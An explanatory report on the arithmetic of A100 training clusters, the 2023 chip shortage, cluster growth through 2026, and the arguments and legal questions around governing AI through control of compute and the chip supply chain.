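# Training clusters of A100 GPUs as a point of control over AI, and the argument that smaller models will spread anyway

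## What a training cluster is and why A100s were scarce

A training cluster is a group of AI chips, often thousands of them, connected by links fast enough for them to train one model together. Companies build the strongest AI models on such clusters, and in early 2023 the usual chip in them was the A100, released by the American chip designer Nvidia in 2020. Because the clusters were large and expensive and the chips were hard to get, many people worried about AI began to argue that governments could control the technology by controlling the clusters. Others replied that the same abilities would soon need far less hardware, so capable models would spread regardless of what happened to the clusters. Both arguments depend on how many chips a model needs, for how long, and who can get them, most of which can be worked out with fairly simple arithmetic.

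### What training does

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that a program uses to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training sets those numbers. The program runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the actual next tokens, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly, then repeats the process with the next batch. Meta introduced LLaMA-65B in February 2023, and its 65 billion parameters soon leaked onto the internet. *LLaMA* (Touvron et al., 2023) reports that Meta trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, which works out to about 350,000 rounds of adjustment.

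One chip cannot do this in any useful time. Meta's run took 2,048 A100s about 21 days, so a single A100 at the same pace would have needed 118 years. The model also would not fit in one chip's memory. At two bytes each, 65 billion parameters fill 130 gigabytes, and the largest A100 holds 80. The program also needs memory for the running records it uses to decide how far to move each parameter. Outsiders attribute 1.8 trillion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4. For a model of that size, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts the parameters and those records together at up to 10.8 terabytes, the entire memory of 135 of the largest A100s.

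Engineers therefore split the work, and how they split it determines what the links have to carry. Patel and Nishball, who write for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describe three methods that large runs combine:

- **Tensor parallelism:** several chips share every layer of the model and swap partial results several times per layer. This moves the most data and tolerates the least delay, so engineers keep it inside one server.
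- **Pipeline parallelism:** each chip holds a few of the layers and hands its output to the next chip. This usually runs between servers on the same fast stretch of network.
- **Data parallelism:** each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch, and the copies add up their proposed changes at the end of the round. It needs the least communication and can run over the slower links between one block of servers and another.

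Nvidia's datasheet for the A100, a type of chip called a GPU, lists a dedicated chip-to-chip link of 600 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for the standard connection inside a computer. Nvidia (2020) marketed servers of up to 16 A100s as "a single gigantic GPU".

The links matter as much as the chips because all the chips work in step. Each round of LLaMA-65B's training lasted about five seconds, and in that time the cluster had to combine proposed changes to 65 billion numbers. No chip could start the next round until the slowest had finished. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, and a broken link can stop the whole run. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each link in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails once every five years on average, the first failure comes after 26 minutes. By the same calculation, a cluster of 25,000 chips would have its first failure in under two hours.

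Connecting GPUs costs more the farther apart they are. The cheaper optical connectors reach about 50 metres. Those that reach between 500 metres and 2 kilometres can cost two and a half times as much, and longer ones cost at least ten times as much. Operators therefore usually put a cluster in one building, or at most on one campus.

### From chips to days

This report uses FLOP for the total number of arithmetic operations and FLOP/s for operations per second. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training at the time. Nvidia's datasheet also lists 624 trillion, but the chip reaches that speed only when half the entries in the data are zeros, which is not the case in ordinary training. The chip has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 400 watts.

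The A100's price is harder to establish. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), an August essay on the chip market, gives a price of $30,000 to $32,000 for a card with the H100, the A100's successor, and quotes a researcher who said the H100 cost one and a half to two times as much as the A100. That implies roughly $15,000 to $21,000 for an A100, though this estimate relies on one researcher's ratio. At those prices, the chips for LLaMA-65B would have cost $31 million to $43 million, excluding networks, buildings and electricity.

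The total work in a training run, its training compute, follows from a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. In a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, as GPT-4 reportedly does, only the parameters in use count. Some formulas use 8 instead of 6, including one from the training software Megatron-LM that *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reproduces. The 8 includes the extra operations needed when chips repeat the prediction step because they don't have room to store its intermediate results. This repetition occupies the chips but doesn't teach the model anything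 more.

Dividing the work by the speed gives the time:

running time = training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. The rest is lost to inefficient software, failures, restarts and waiting for data to cross the links between chips.

For LLaMA-65B, 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion is about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 2,048 A100s had a combined peak of 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and would have finished in just under ten days at full speed. They took 21 days, so utilisation was about 47%. Meta measured 380 tokens per second per chip, which is 148 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, also about 47% of peak. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* gives 49.46% for the same run. A small gap is expected, because its fuller count includes some operations between tokens that the rule of thumb leaves out.

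LLaMA-65B is the easy case because Meta published the inputs. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's training compute, chip count or running time, so every available figure is an outside estimate. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, said only that their information came "from many sources". A year later, Patel and Nishball gave about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, on roughly 20,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that reposts leaked figures, gives the same compute and running time but 25,000 A100s, at 32% to 36% utilisation. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* gives a range of 10,000 to 25,000 A100s. The formula can at least test which of these estimates are internally consistent.

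| Run | Training FLOP | A100s | Days at full speed | Reported days | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 2,048 | 10 | 21 | 47% |
| GPT-4, high count | 2.15 × 10^25 | 25,000 | 32 | 90–100 | 32–35% |
| GPT-4, middle count | 2.15 × 10^25 | 20,000 | 40 | 90–100 | 40–44% |
| GPT-4, low count | 2.15 × 10^25 | 10,000 | 80 | 90–100 | 80–89% |

The low count can't be right because it implies 80% utilisation, far above anything that laboratories report. Patel and Nishball put the best utilisation on very large runs in 2024 at 35% to 40%, and those runs used newer chips. Either of the other counts could be right, but the sources should not be treated as independent, since their identical total of 2.15 × 10^25 operations suggests a common origin. This report uses 25,000 chips from here on. At that count, training GPT-4 took roughly three months on perhaps $375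 million to $525 million worth of A100s, and used about forty times as much compute as training LLaMA-65B.

In the leaked figures, eight-way tensor parallelism and fifteen-way pipeline parallelism spread one copy of the model across 120 chips, so 25,000 A100s would have held about 208 copies, all training in step. The 120 is slightly below the 135 above, probably because some of the records were split between copies. *GPT-4 Tokens* attributes the low utilisation partly to an "absurd number of failures", each of which sent the run back to a saved version.

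Outsiders use the same equation to estimate the training compute of models whose details companies don't disclose. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, knows what hardware was used, it multiplies the number of chips by the training time and an assumed utilisation. It prefers to count operations from the model's design and data when it knows those, because the utilisation is usually a guess.

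### The shortage of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the large technology companies and many start-ups all wanted thousands of the same chips. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* gives a detailed contemporary account of what followed. It relies on conversations with cloud executives and engineers, many of them anonymous, and includes the caveat that its demand estimates could be "wildly overstated". Its account of who had chips is probably more reliable than its estimates of total demand.

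By that summer most buyers preferred the H100, but those who settled for the A100 still had to wait. An executive at a private cloud company reported that every customer training across several servers asked for one or the other. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, sold a comparable chip but had few available, and by some accounts switching to it took months of software work. Nvidia's older V100 did not support the 16-bit number format that keeps large training runs stable. Inference, or running finished models, also took A100s, and the bigger freely available models of 2023 needed two each.

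Few organisations held A100s in quantity. By the essay's count, Meta had about 21,000, Tesla 7,000 and the image-generation company Stability AI 5,000, while OpenAI used Microsoft's. By the formula, at the utilisation reported for GPT-4, these companies could have repeated the GPT-4 run using all their A100s in just under four months for Meta, eleven for Tesla and fifteen for Stability AI. Far more people could train much smaller models. Falcon-40B, a 40-billion-parameter model from Abu Dhabi, was trained on 384 A100s.

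By August 2023, Microsoft's and Google's clouds were effectively full for customers who wanted to rent hundreds or thousands of H100s, and Amazon's was nearly full. One anonymous source said Microsoft was rationing GPUs among its own employees. Nvidia raised prices somewhat, but not enough to bring demand down to supply, and according to the essay it ultimately allocated the chips to the customers it preferred.

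Making an H100 took about six months, by one unconfirmed estimate, and big customers seem to have reserved factory time a year or more ahead. Anyone whose order exceeded what Nvidia had planned for was therefore likely to wait at least six months.

The constraints were packaging and memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of both chips, could start enough wafers, the discs from which it cuts them, but it lacked capacity for CoWoS, a later packaging step that mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a single base. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips and which is notoriously difficult to make. The South Korean firm SK Hynix produced the most, Samsung somewhat less and the American firm Micron far less. With so few firms at each step, the supply chain came to look like a way for governments to control AI.

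### Clusters and scarcity in 2026

The A100 is now two generations old. The H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s, 3.2 times the A100's. In actual training, its speed was closer to 2.3 times the A100's, according to measurements in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*. Newer chips have since displaced the H100 too. By January 2026, the B300 accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 for less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

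Clusters have grown faster than chips have improved. In March 2025 the largest was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built from 200,000 chips at a hardware cost of $7 billion, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The paper also reports that the performance of leading systems had been doubling every nine months, and that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in its data and China 15%. In December 2025, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site at the time, Microsoft's in Atlanta, could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In late May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with the computing power of 760,000 H100s. That is equivalent to about 2.4 million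 A100s, or nearly a hundred GPT-4 clusters. Epoch AI projected that a different site would pass the equivalent of a million H100s that summer.

In November 2026, the largest AI data center by power capacity was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts, more than San Diego's average draw. The 25,000 A100s used to train GPT-4 would have drawn about 10 megawatts, counting only the chips. Epoch AI bases its estimates largely on satellite images and permits, and expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A company may also divide a site among many jobs, so a training run may use only part of it.

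Computing power on the scale of 2023 is no longer scarce. The Decoder reports more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, equal to some 47 million A100s. GPT-4's cluster would be about 1/1,900 of that. The shortage is now in what the next very large cluster needs, above all electricity and memory.

Power limits how many GPUs anyone can run in one place. In 2024, Patel and Nishball could find no single building that could handle the 150 megawatts that 100,000 H100s require. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters above that size are now outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions. Morales (2026) reported in September, in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, that Musk's firm, now called SpaceXAI, is building its own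 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems fully online.

Memory was a bottleneck in 2023 and is a worse one now. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, traces shortages across several industries to AI's demand for HBM. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes HBM, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments grew only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, so the average price must have risen to about four and a half times its earlier level. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts longer delivery times for companies building AI infrastructure and cites forecasts of shortage through at least 2027. Herbst (2026) reported in November, in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, that the head of the Taiwanese memory supplier Team Group thinks supply is unlikely to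 catch up before late 2028. His business benefits when buyers worry about shortages, but the price figures support his view.

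## Why large clusters are argued to be governable

In February 2024, nineteen researchers from universities, research institutes and OpenAI published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which sets out at length the case for governing AI through its chips. They argue that compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, largely determines how capable the strongest models are, and that governments can find, count and withhold compute more easily than anything else that goes into a model. If both claims are right, whoever controls the large clusters has some control over the strongest AI.

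Sastry and several co-authors worked at OpenAI. Rules on large clusters would bind the company and might also shield it from smaller competitors. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion on this point "healthy" and add that no author necessarily endorses every statement in it.

### Compute and capability

The compute used to train notable models grew about 350 million-fold in thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. The number of operations a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, which accounts for a factor of about 40 to 90. The remaining factor of several million came from developers spending more, mostly on larger clusters.

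Developers kept spending on compute because it reliably improved their models. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow, a pattern described by scaling laws. These laws are less useful for predicting how well a model will do a particular job, and some abilities have appeared suddenly. A regulator who knows a model's training compute can therefore roughly estimate its general strength but cannot reliably predict what it can do. For this reason, the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

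Specialised models are the main exception. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Meta's 2,048 A100s could have trained it in under four days at the pace of the LLaMA-65B run. Sastry and colleagues accept that if a model of this size were dangerous, rules on large clusters would miss it.

Most industries face rules on harmful use, but Sastry and colleagues argue that the use of AI models is too hard to see, which is a reason to regulate their development. One copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips to run, and theft or a public release can put copies anywhere. Some harms also spread far beyond the place where the model runs. For example, a design for a new pathogen is still dangerous after it leaves the computer that produced it. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its day,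 happens less often and is easier to notice.

### What makes chips easier to control than ideas

Large clusters are detectable because they need a lot of power and space. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and they cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Such a site needs permits and a grid connection, and it is visible in satellite images. By contrast, the parameters of LLaMA-65B fit on a portable drive, and people can share a new training method in conversation.

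Detection has limits, though. An operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Satellite images also don't show what a data centre's computers are doing. Most large data centres do ordinary computing, and learning which ones train AI requires help from the operators.

Chips are also excludable, meaning that their holder can keep others from using them. A chip working for one customer isn't available to another at the same time, and the operator can disconnect anyone. Data and algorithms stop being excludable once someone publishes them, because they are so easy to copy. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Trained weights, the parameters of a finished model, are excludable while a company keeps them secret, but not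 after someone leaks, steals or publishes them.

Renting makes it harder to deny chips to particular customers, since those who can't buy them may use somebody else's from abroad. The US Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement in November 2026 to limit this, covering chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

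The third advantage is that compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and link bandwidth, so they can use the arithmetic in the previous section to work out which training runs an inventory makes possible. Talent can't be measured this way. Citation counts are a crude guide to a researcher's value, and governments have good reasons not to track researchers like equipment. Counting chips is harder from outside. Epoch AI notes that companies don't disclose exact sales for most chips and periods, so it estimates totals from revenue and other indirect evidence. A regulator with the legal power to demand sales records could produce a much more accurate count.

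Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other inputs, and against the finished model, on these properties and on how few suppliers there are:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
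| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, and several are debatable. For example, the "medium" rating for the excludability of algorithms seems too high given the RSA episode. But compute seems to deserve first or joint first place in every row.

### The supply chain, step by step

A government can't watch every chip buyer in the world, but it may not need to if only a few firms can make the chips. The fabrication figures come from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Voronoi, a data-graphics site, gives AI chip shipments in H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips.

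| Step | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, 2024 | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Fabrication of all kinds of chips, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2023 | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Three main makers, SK Hynix the largest |
| AI chip design, by computing power shipped, fourth quarter of 2025 | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon (US), Huawei (China) | 65.5%, 21.6%, 5.0%, 4.9%, 2.9% |
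| Ownership of AI compute, fourth quarter of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (US) | 71% together |

**Lithography machines** use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV at a significant loss of efficiency. If so, a country cut off from ASML's EUV machines could still make advanced chips, but fewer of them and at a higher cost.

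**Fabrication.** TSMC's 72.5% share of the foundry market covers every kind of chip made for outside customers, and it probably understates the company's hold on AI chips. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the foundry market for its most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, a report by 蘇 (2026) for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, attributes a 20% jump in SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 mainly to consumer electronics firms stocking up, supporting chips for AI equipment, and flash memory. The jump is therefore weak evidence of a Chinese rival to TSMC in AI processors, which kept TSMC's advanced production lines full.

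The two larger memory makers are South Korean, so a government that wanted to use memory as a point of control would need Seoul's cooperation. Samsung appears twice in the supply chain, as a memory maker and as a foundry that has been gaining orders for base dies, the bottom layer of a memory stack.

**Design.** Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at more than 90%. The 65.5% in the table covers all AI chips, including Google's TPUs, which are not GPUs, so Nvidia's share has probably fallen by less than the difference between the two figures. The four US designers together supplied about 97% of the computing power that the five firms shipped, which is a more useful figure for the US government than Nvidia's share alone.

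Most AI developers rent their chips, so a few cloud companies are in a position to notice very large training runs and refuse them. The share of AI compute held by the five companies in the table rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% by the end of 2025, although Epoch AI's data doesn't capture every owner. Epoch AI finds that Google held the most because of its TPUs.

Sastry and colleagues also stress that this supply chain responds slowly to demand. New entrants face high barriers, and existing firms take a long time to expand, as the memory shortage of 2026 illustrates. The delay frustrates buyers but gives regulators time to see new capacity coming.

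### Seeing, steering and enforcing

Control of compute is meant to give governments three capacities, which Sastry and colleagues call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is able to build what. A law that requires safety tests before a frontier training run achieves little if nobody in government knows the run is happening. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of their largest clusters. Proposed measures include an international register of AI chips and a requirement that cloud companies report very large jobs. A government that knows a cluster is under construction can also estimate what its owner will be able to train.

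Allocation means influencing who gets to build AI. Export controls do this by denying chips to some buyers, but governments can also subsidise chips for academics, poorer countries or research on defences against AI misuse. Several governments could pool their chips in a joint project. The most ambitious version is a public reserve of compute so large that releasing chips to the market or holding them back would speed up or slow down AI development as a whole.

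Enforcement means stopping a developer who breaks the rules. A cloud company can cut off a customer. Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that can form only small clusters, chips that stop working without a valid licence, and a "start switch" for large training runs that several parties must approve together. They compare the switch to nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person to open. They describe it as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases, and they disagree about which of these measures would be desirable.

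### What happens when chips are no longer scarce

In 2023 the GPU shortage kept most people from using large clusters. Any part of the argument that large clusters can be governed that relies on this shortage should weaken as the shortage ends.

Epoch AI points out that even if chips lasted forever, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI computing power. Used A100s therefore don't threaten anyone's control of frontier AI. Training runs that use a fixed amount of computing power are much harder to control. GPT-4's cluster is now such a small part of the world's stock of AI chips that a regulator would have to account for nearly all of them to prevent every run of that size.

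Based on Sastry and colleagues' inputs, a GPT-4-sized training run on rented H100s cost about $100 million in early 2024. If operations per dollar kept doubling every two to two and a half years, the same run would cost roughly $40 million to $50 million at the end of 2026, though the memory shortage may have interrupted that trend. Many companies and almost any government could afford either amount, but an individual could not.

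Rival chipmakers are a harder test of the argument. In the last quarter of 2025 Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s, the least of the five designers but still equal to about 420,000 A100s, or seventeen GPT-4 clusters. Epoch AI found no evidence of significant sales outside China and attributes all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers. Google's TPUs are also becoming an alternative to Nvidia's chips for outside buyers. Epoch AI (2026) reported in April that Broadcom planned to sell them to customers such as Anthropic. This reduces Nvidia's power to choose who gets chips but hardly changes the US government's, because Google and Broadcom are also American companies. Exclusion depends on how many governments have authority over a capable supplier, and of these rivals only Huawei adds to that number.

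Sastry and colleagues expect buyers who can't get the best chips to smuggle them, rent them, or use larger numbers of weaker ones. They also warn that, over time, controls on China strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would leave the United States with less influence than it had before the controls.

Sastry and colleagues answer the argument that smaller models will spread anyway by distinguishing relative from absolute capability. Each year it takes less compute to reach a given level of capability, but as long as more compute keeps producing more capability, the strongest models will still come from the few who own the largest clusters. This answer is good if the danger lies in the newest and strongest models, but weak if the danger begins at a fixed level, such as the ability to help an amateur make a pathogen, because that level will eventually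 be reachable on computers nobody controls. Sastry and colleagues accept this and suggest that society use the governable clusters, while they are still ahead, to develop defences against what the ungovernable ones will later make possible.

### The costs the authors concede

Controlling compute can do harm even when it works. Records of who runs what on which computers can reveal private information and trade secrets, and AI companies often keep even the amount of compute they use secret. Rivals or foreign spies could steal such records from a regulator. Checks on cloud customers may begin with a few companies and spread to much of the industry as ordinary projects use more compute.

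The larger worry is concentration of power. A government that can switch off chips could abuse that power, and established companies may persuade it to act against their competitors. Requiring several parties to approve a training run does not necessarily solve this, because it stops any one of them from acting recklessly but also gives each of them a veto over technical progress.

Sastry and colleagues propose exempting consumer hardware and small clusters to limit the damage regulation could do. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules could in principle leave almost everyone unaffected. They would also reserve advance controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards, limit by statute what regulators may demand, and allow appeals to the courts. But the exemption would leave some dangerous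 uses of small computers uncontrolled. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published, with one GPU and $200.

These safeguards may also conflict with effectiveness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the mechanisms best able to verify and enforce also provoke the most severe political objections. Some of these objections come from abroad. Countries with few AI chips have little say in a system that works through chips, and those with none have almost no say. Richer allies object too. France's AI Commission complained that Executive Order 14110 would contribute to "reinforcing American dominance", according to Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*.

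### Legal objections in the United States

American courts could block some of these measures even if the politics allowed them, and one objection concerns who has the authority to act. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) identifies two statutes behind Executive Order 14110. The Defense Production Act supported the duty to report clusters, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act supported the duty of cloud companies to report foreign customers who train frontier models. The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law for securing military supplies, and critics said the order stretched it too far.

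Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, largely agree with the critics. The act lets a president put government orders first, forbid the hoarding of scarce materials and compel companies to provide information. They argue that advanced GPUs might count as a scarce material but that model weights could not, because anyone can copy them. But a power to secure resources for the government is different from a power to keep them from other people. The Supreme Court has also made it riskier to stretch existing laws to new purposes. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political significance, and since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its powers.

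This is an objection to presidents acting alone, and Congress could answer it by passing a statute. No one challenged the order in court in the fifteen months before President Trump revoked it. But under a statute, an agency would have to justify its criteria with evidence or risk a court striking them down as arbitrary, and Mark and Scher doubt that this process can keep pace with AI. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review their thresholds at least once a year, which would be fast for an American agency.

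Chips are the easiest input to control physically, and they are also among the easiest to control legally because they raise fewer free speech problems than the alternatives. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment does not cover hardware and probably does not cover weights, since weights instruct a machine rather than communicate between people. It probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss.

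Monitoring is more open to legal challenge, and the risk depends on what the government asks for. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, distinguishes usage figures from the contents of a customer's files. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for business records they voluntarily give a company, so a cloud provider could probably report how many chips a customer used and for how long. Encrypted data and models are different because the customer has deliberately kept them private. If a law forced providers to search that material, courts might treat the providers as government agents and require a warrant.

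Lu makes a similar distinction about compelled speech. Courts usually allow the government to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures from businesses. A draft Commerce Department rule of January 2024 went further by asking cloud companies to report foreign customers' models that could assist malicious cyber activity, a judgement the companies may be unable to make. Lu thinks an order to build a way around encryption would probably fail because it would force a company to write code against its will. Apple made that argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a suspect's iPhone, but the FBI unlocked it another way before the courts settled the question.

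Bernabei and colleagues think careful design can meet much of the privacy objection. For example, a monitoring system could record whether a run had passed a compute threshold without collecting the training data. They also note that the largest American laboratories had said they were willing to work with the government on safety. In December 2025, however, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that makes developers publish general information about their training data. A federal judge let the law stand for now, but Lawfare reports that he examined it more strictly than is usual for disclosure laws and warned that xAI might still win on free speech grounds. This makes Lu's prediction that courts would readily accept factual reporting seem somewhat less likely to hold.

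xAI also argued that the law took its property without compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets count as property under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, and public disclosure destroys a secret's value. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, expects more such claims, because AI companies rely heavily on trade secrecy. He advises legislators to avoid promising secrecy for what companies submit, since such a promise strengthens a later claim if the government publishes the material, and to provide arbitration for companies that want compensation. Reports on clusters should be easier to defend than AB 2013 on this point, provided that they go to a regulator and stay there.

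## Who wants clusters controlled, who opposes it, and why

The public campaign against large training runs began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, released an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also wanted regulators to track "large pools of computational capability". More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

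No laboratory stopped, and Musk founded xAI, which later built Colossus, that same year. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so outsiders couldn't tell how many chips the proposed limit meant.

Some people who now want to slow AI down still think the letter was a mistake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody in 2023 had a good use for the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a fair objection to a pause for research, but it is less convincing against a pause for building institutions, such as chip registers and inspection arrangements, which take years to set up and which governments still mostly lack.

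Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later he argued in TIME that governments should shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. The cap would fall over the years to offset better algorithms. Militaries would get no exemption, and states would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky thought the risk of war was worth taking because he expected superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone.

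The falling cap is an early answer to the argument that smaller models will spread anyway. Its drawback is that a cap that kept falling as algorithms improved would eventually restrict hardware that universities and small companies own, and perhaps hardware that people have at home.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, made the demand more concrete. Its *Building the Pause Button* argues that no country will pause alone, because it would bear the whole economic cost and share the safety benefit with everyone else. The group therefore wants an international agreement enforced through the chip supply chain. Its standard example is GPT-4's 25,000 A100s, which it prices at $10,000 each, or $250 million in total. That is well below the range estimated earlier, but either sum is too large to spend unnoticed. The group wants governments to locate existing chips and require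 firmware that stops a chip from working without a licence.

PauseAI also notes that ASML's lithography machines reportedly have remote kill switches, and concludes that the pause button already exists in some important ways. This seems too optimistic, because disabling the machines would stop the production of new advanced chips but would not affect the millions already in data centres. On software, the group points out that governments ban some kinds of information. But those bans work imperfectly, and the failure to contain RSA encryption is a closer precedent for AI software.

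### The case against controls

Opponents of such plans include investors, open-source developers, chip companies and people who distrust governments in general. Their reasons vary, but they often worry that large companies will write the rules, that very few people or organizations will control AI, and that people will die because of delays.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen raised two of these worries in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World* he compared AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was evil and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. He thought AI's bootleggers were chief executives who hoped for a government-approved cartel that would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, he argued that any slowdown would kill people whom AI could have saved.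 His firm invests in AI start-ups, so he also has a financial interest in how AI is regulated. Andreessen is close to an online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose members think faster technological progress is the best way to improve human life and want as few restrictions on it as possible.

The argument from lost benefits has support well outside that movement. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. How many of these benefits would be lost depends on what a control stops. A limit on training larger models would let hospitals and researchers keep the models they already have, whereas shutting down every large cluster would also take away much of the hardware those models run on.

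Some opponents want laws that protect access to computing before controls are imposed. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in 2025. It allows state and local governments to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This standard resembles the strictest test American courts apply to limits on constitutional rights. ALEC, an association of mostly conservative state legislators, has promoted a model version for other states. These laws can block a state's own rules on clusters, but Congress could still impose controls because valid federal law overrides state law. The federal government also controls chip exports.

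Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the fullest recent statement from the open-source side. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the open letter, dated 24 July, by early August. It defends open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The signatories argue that keeping advanced AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers. With open weights, suppliers can't lock in customers who run their own copies, and outside researchers can examine the models for flaws. The signatories ask the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute.

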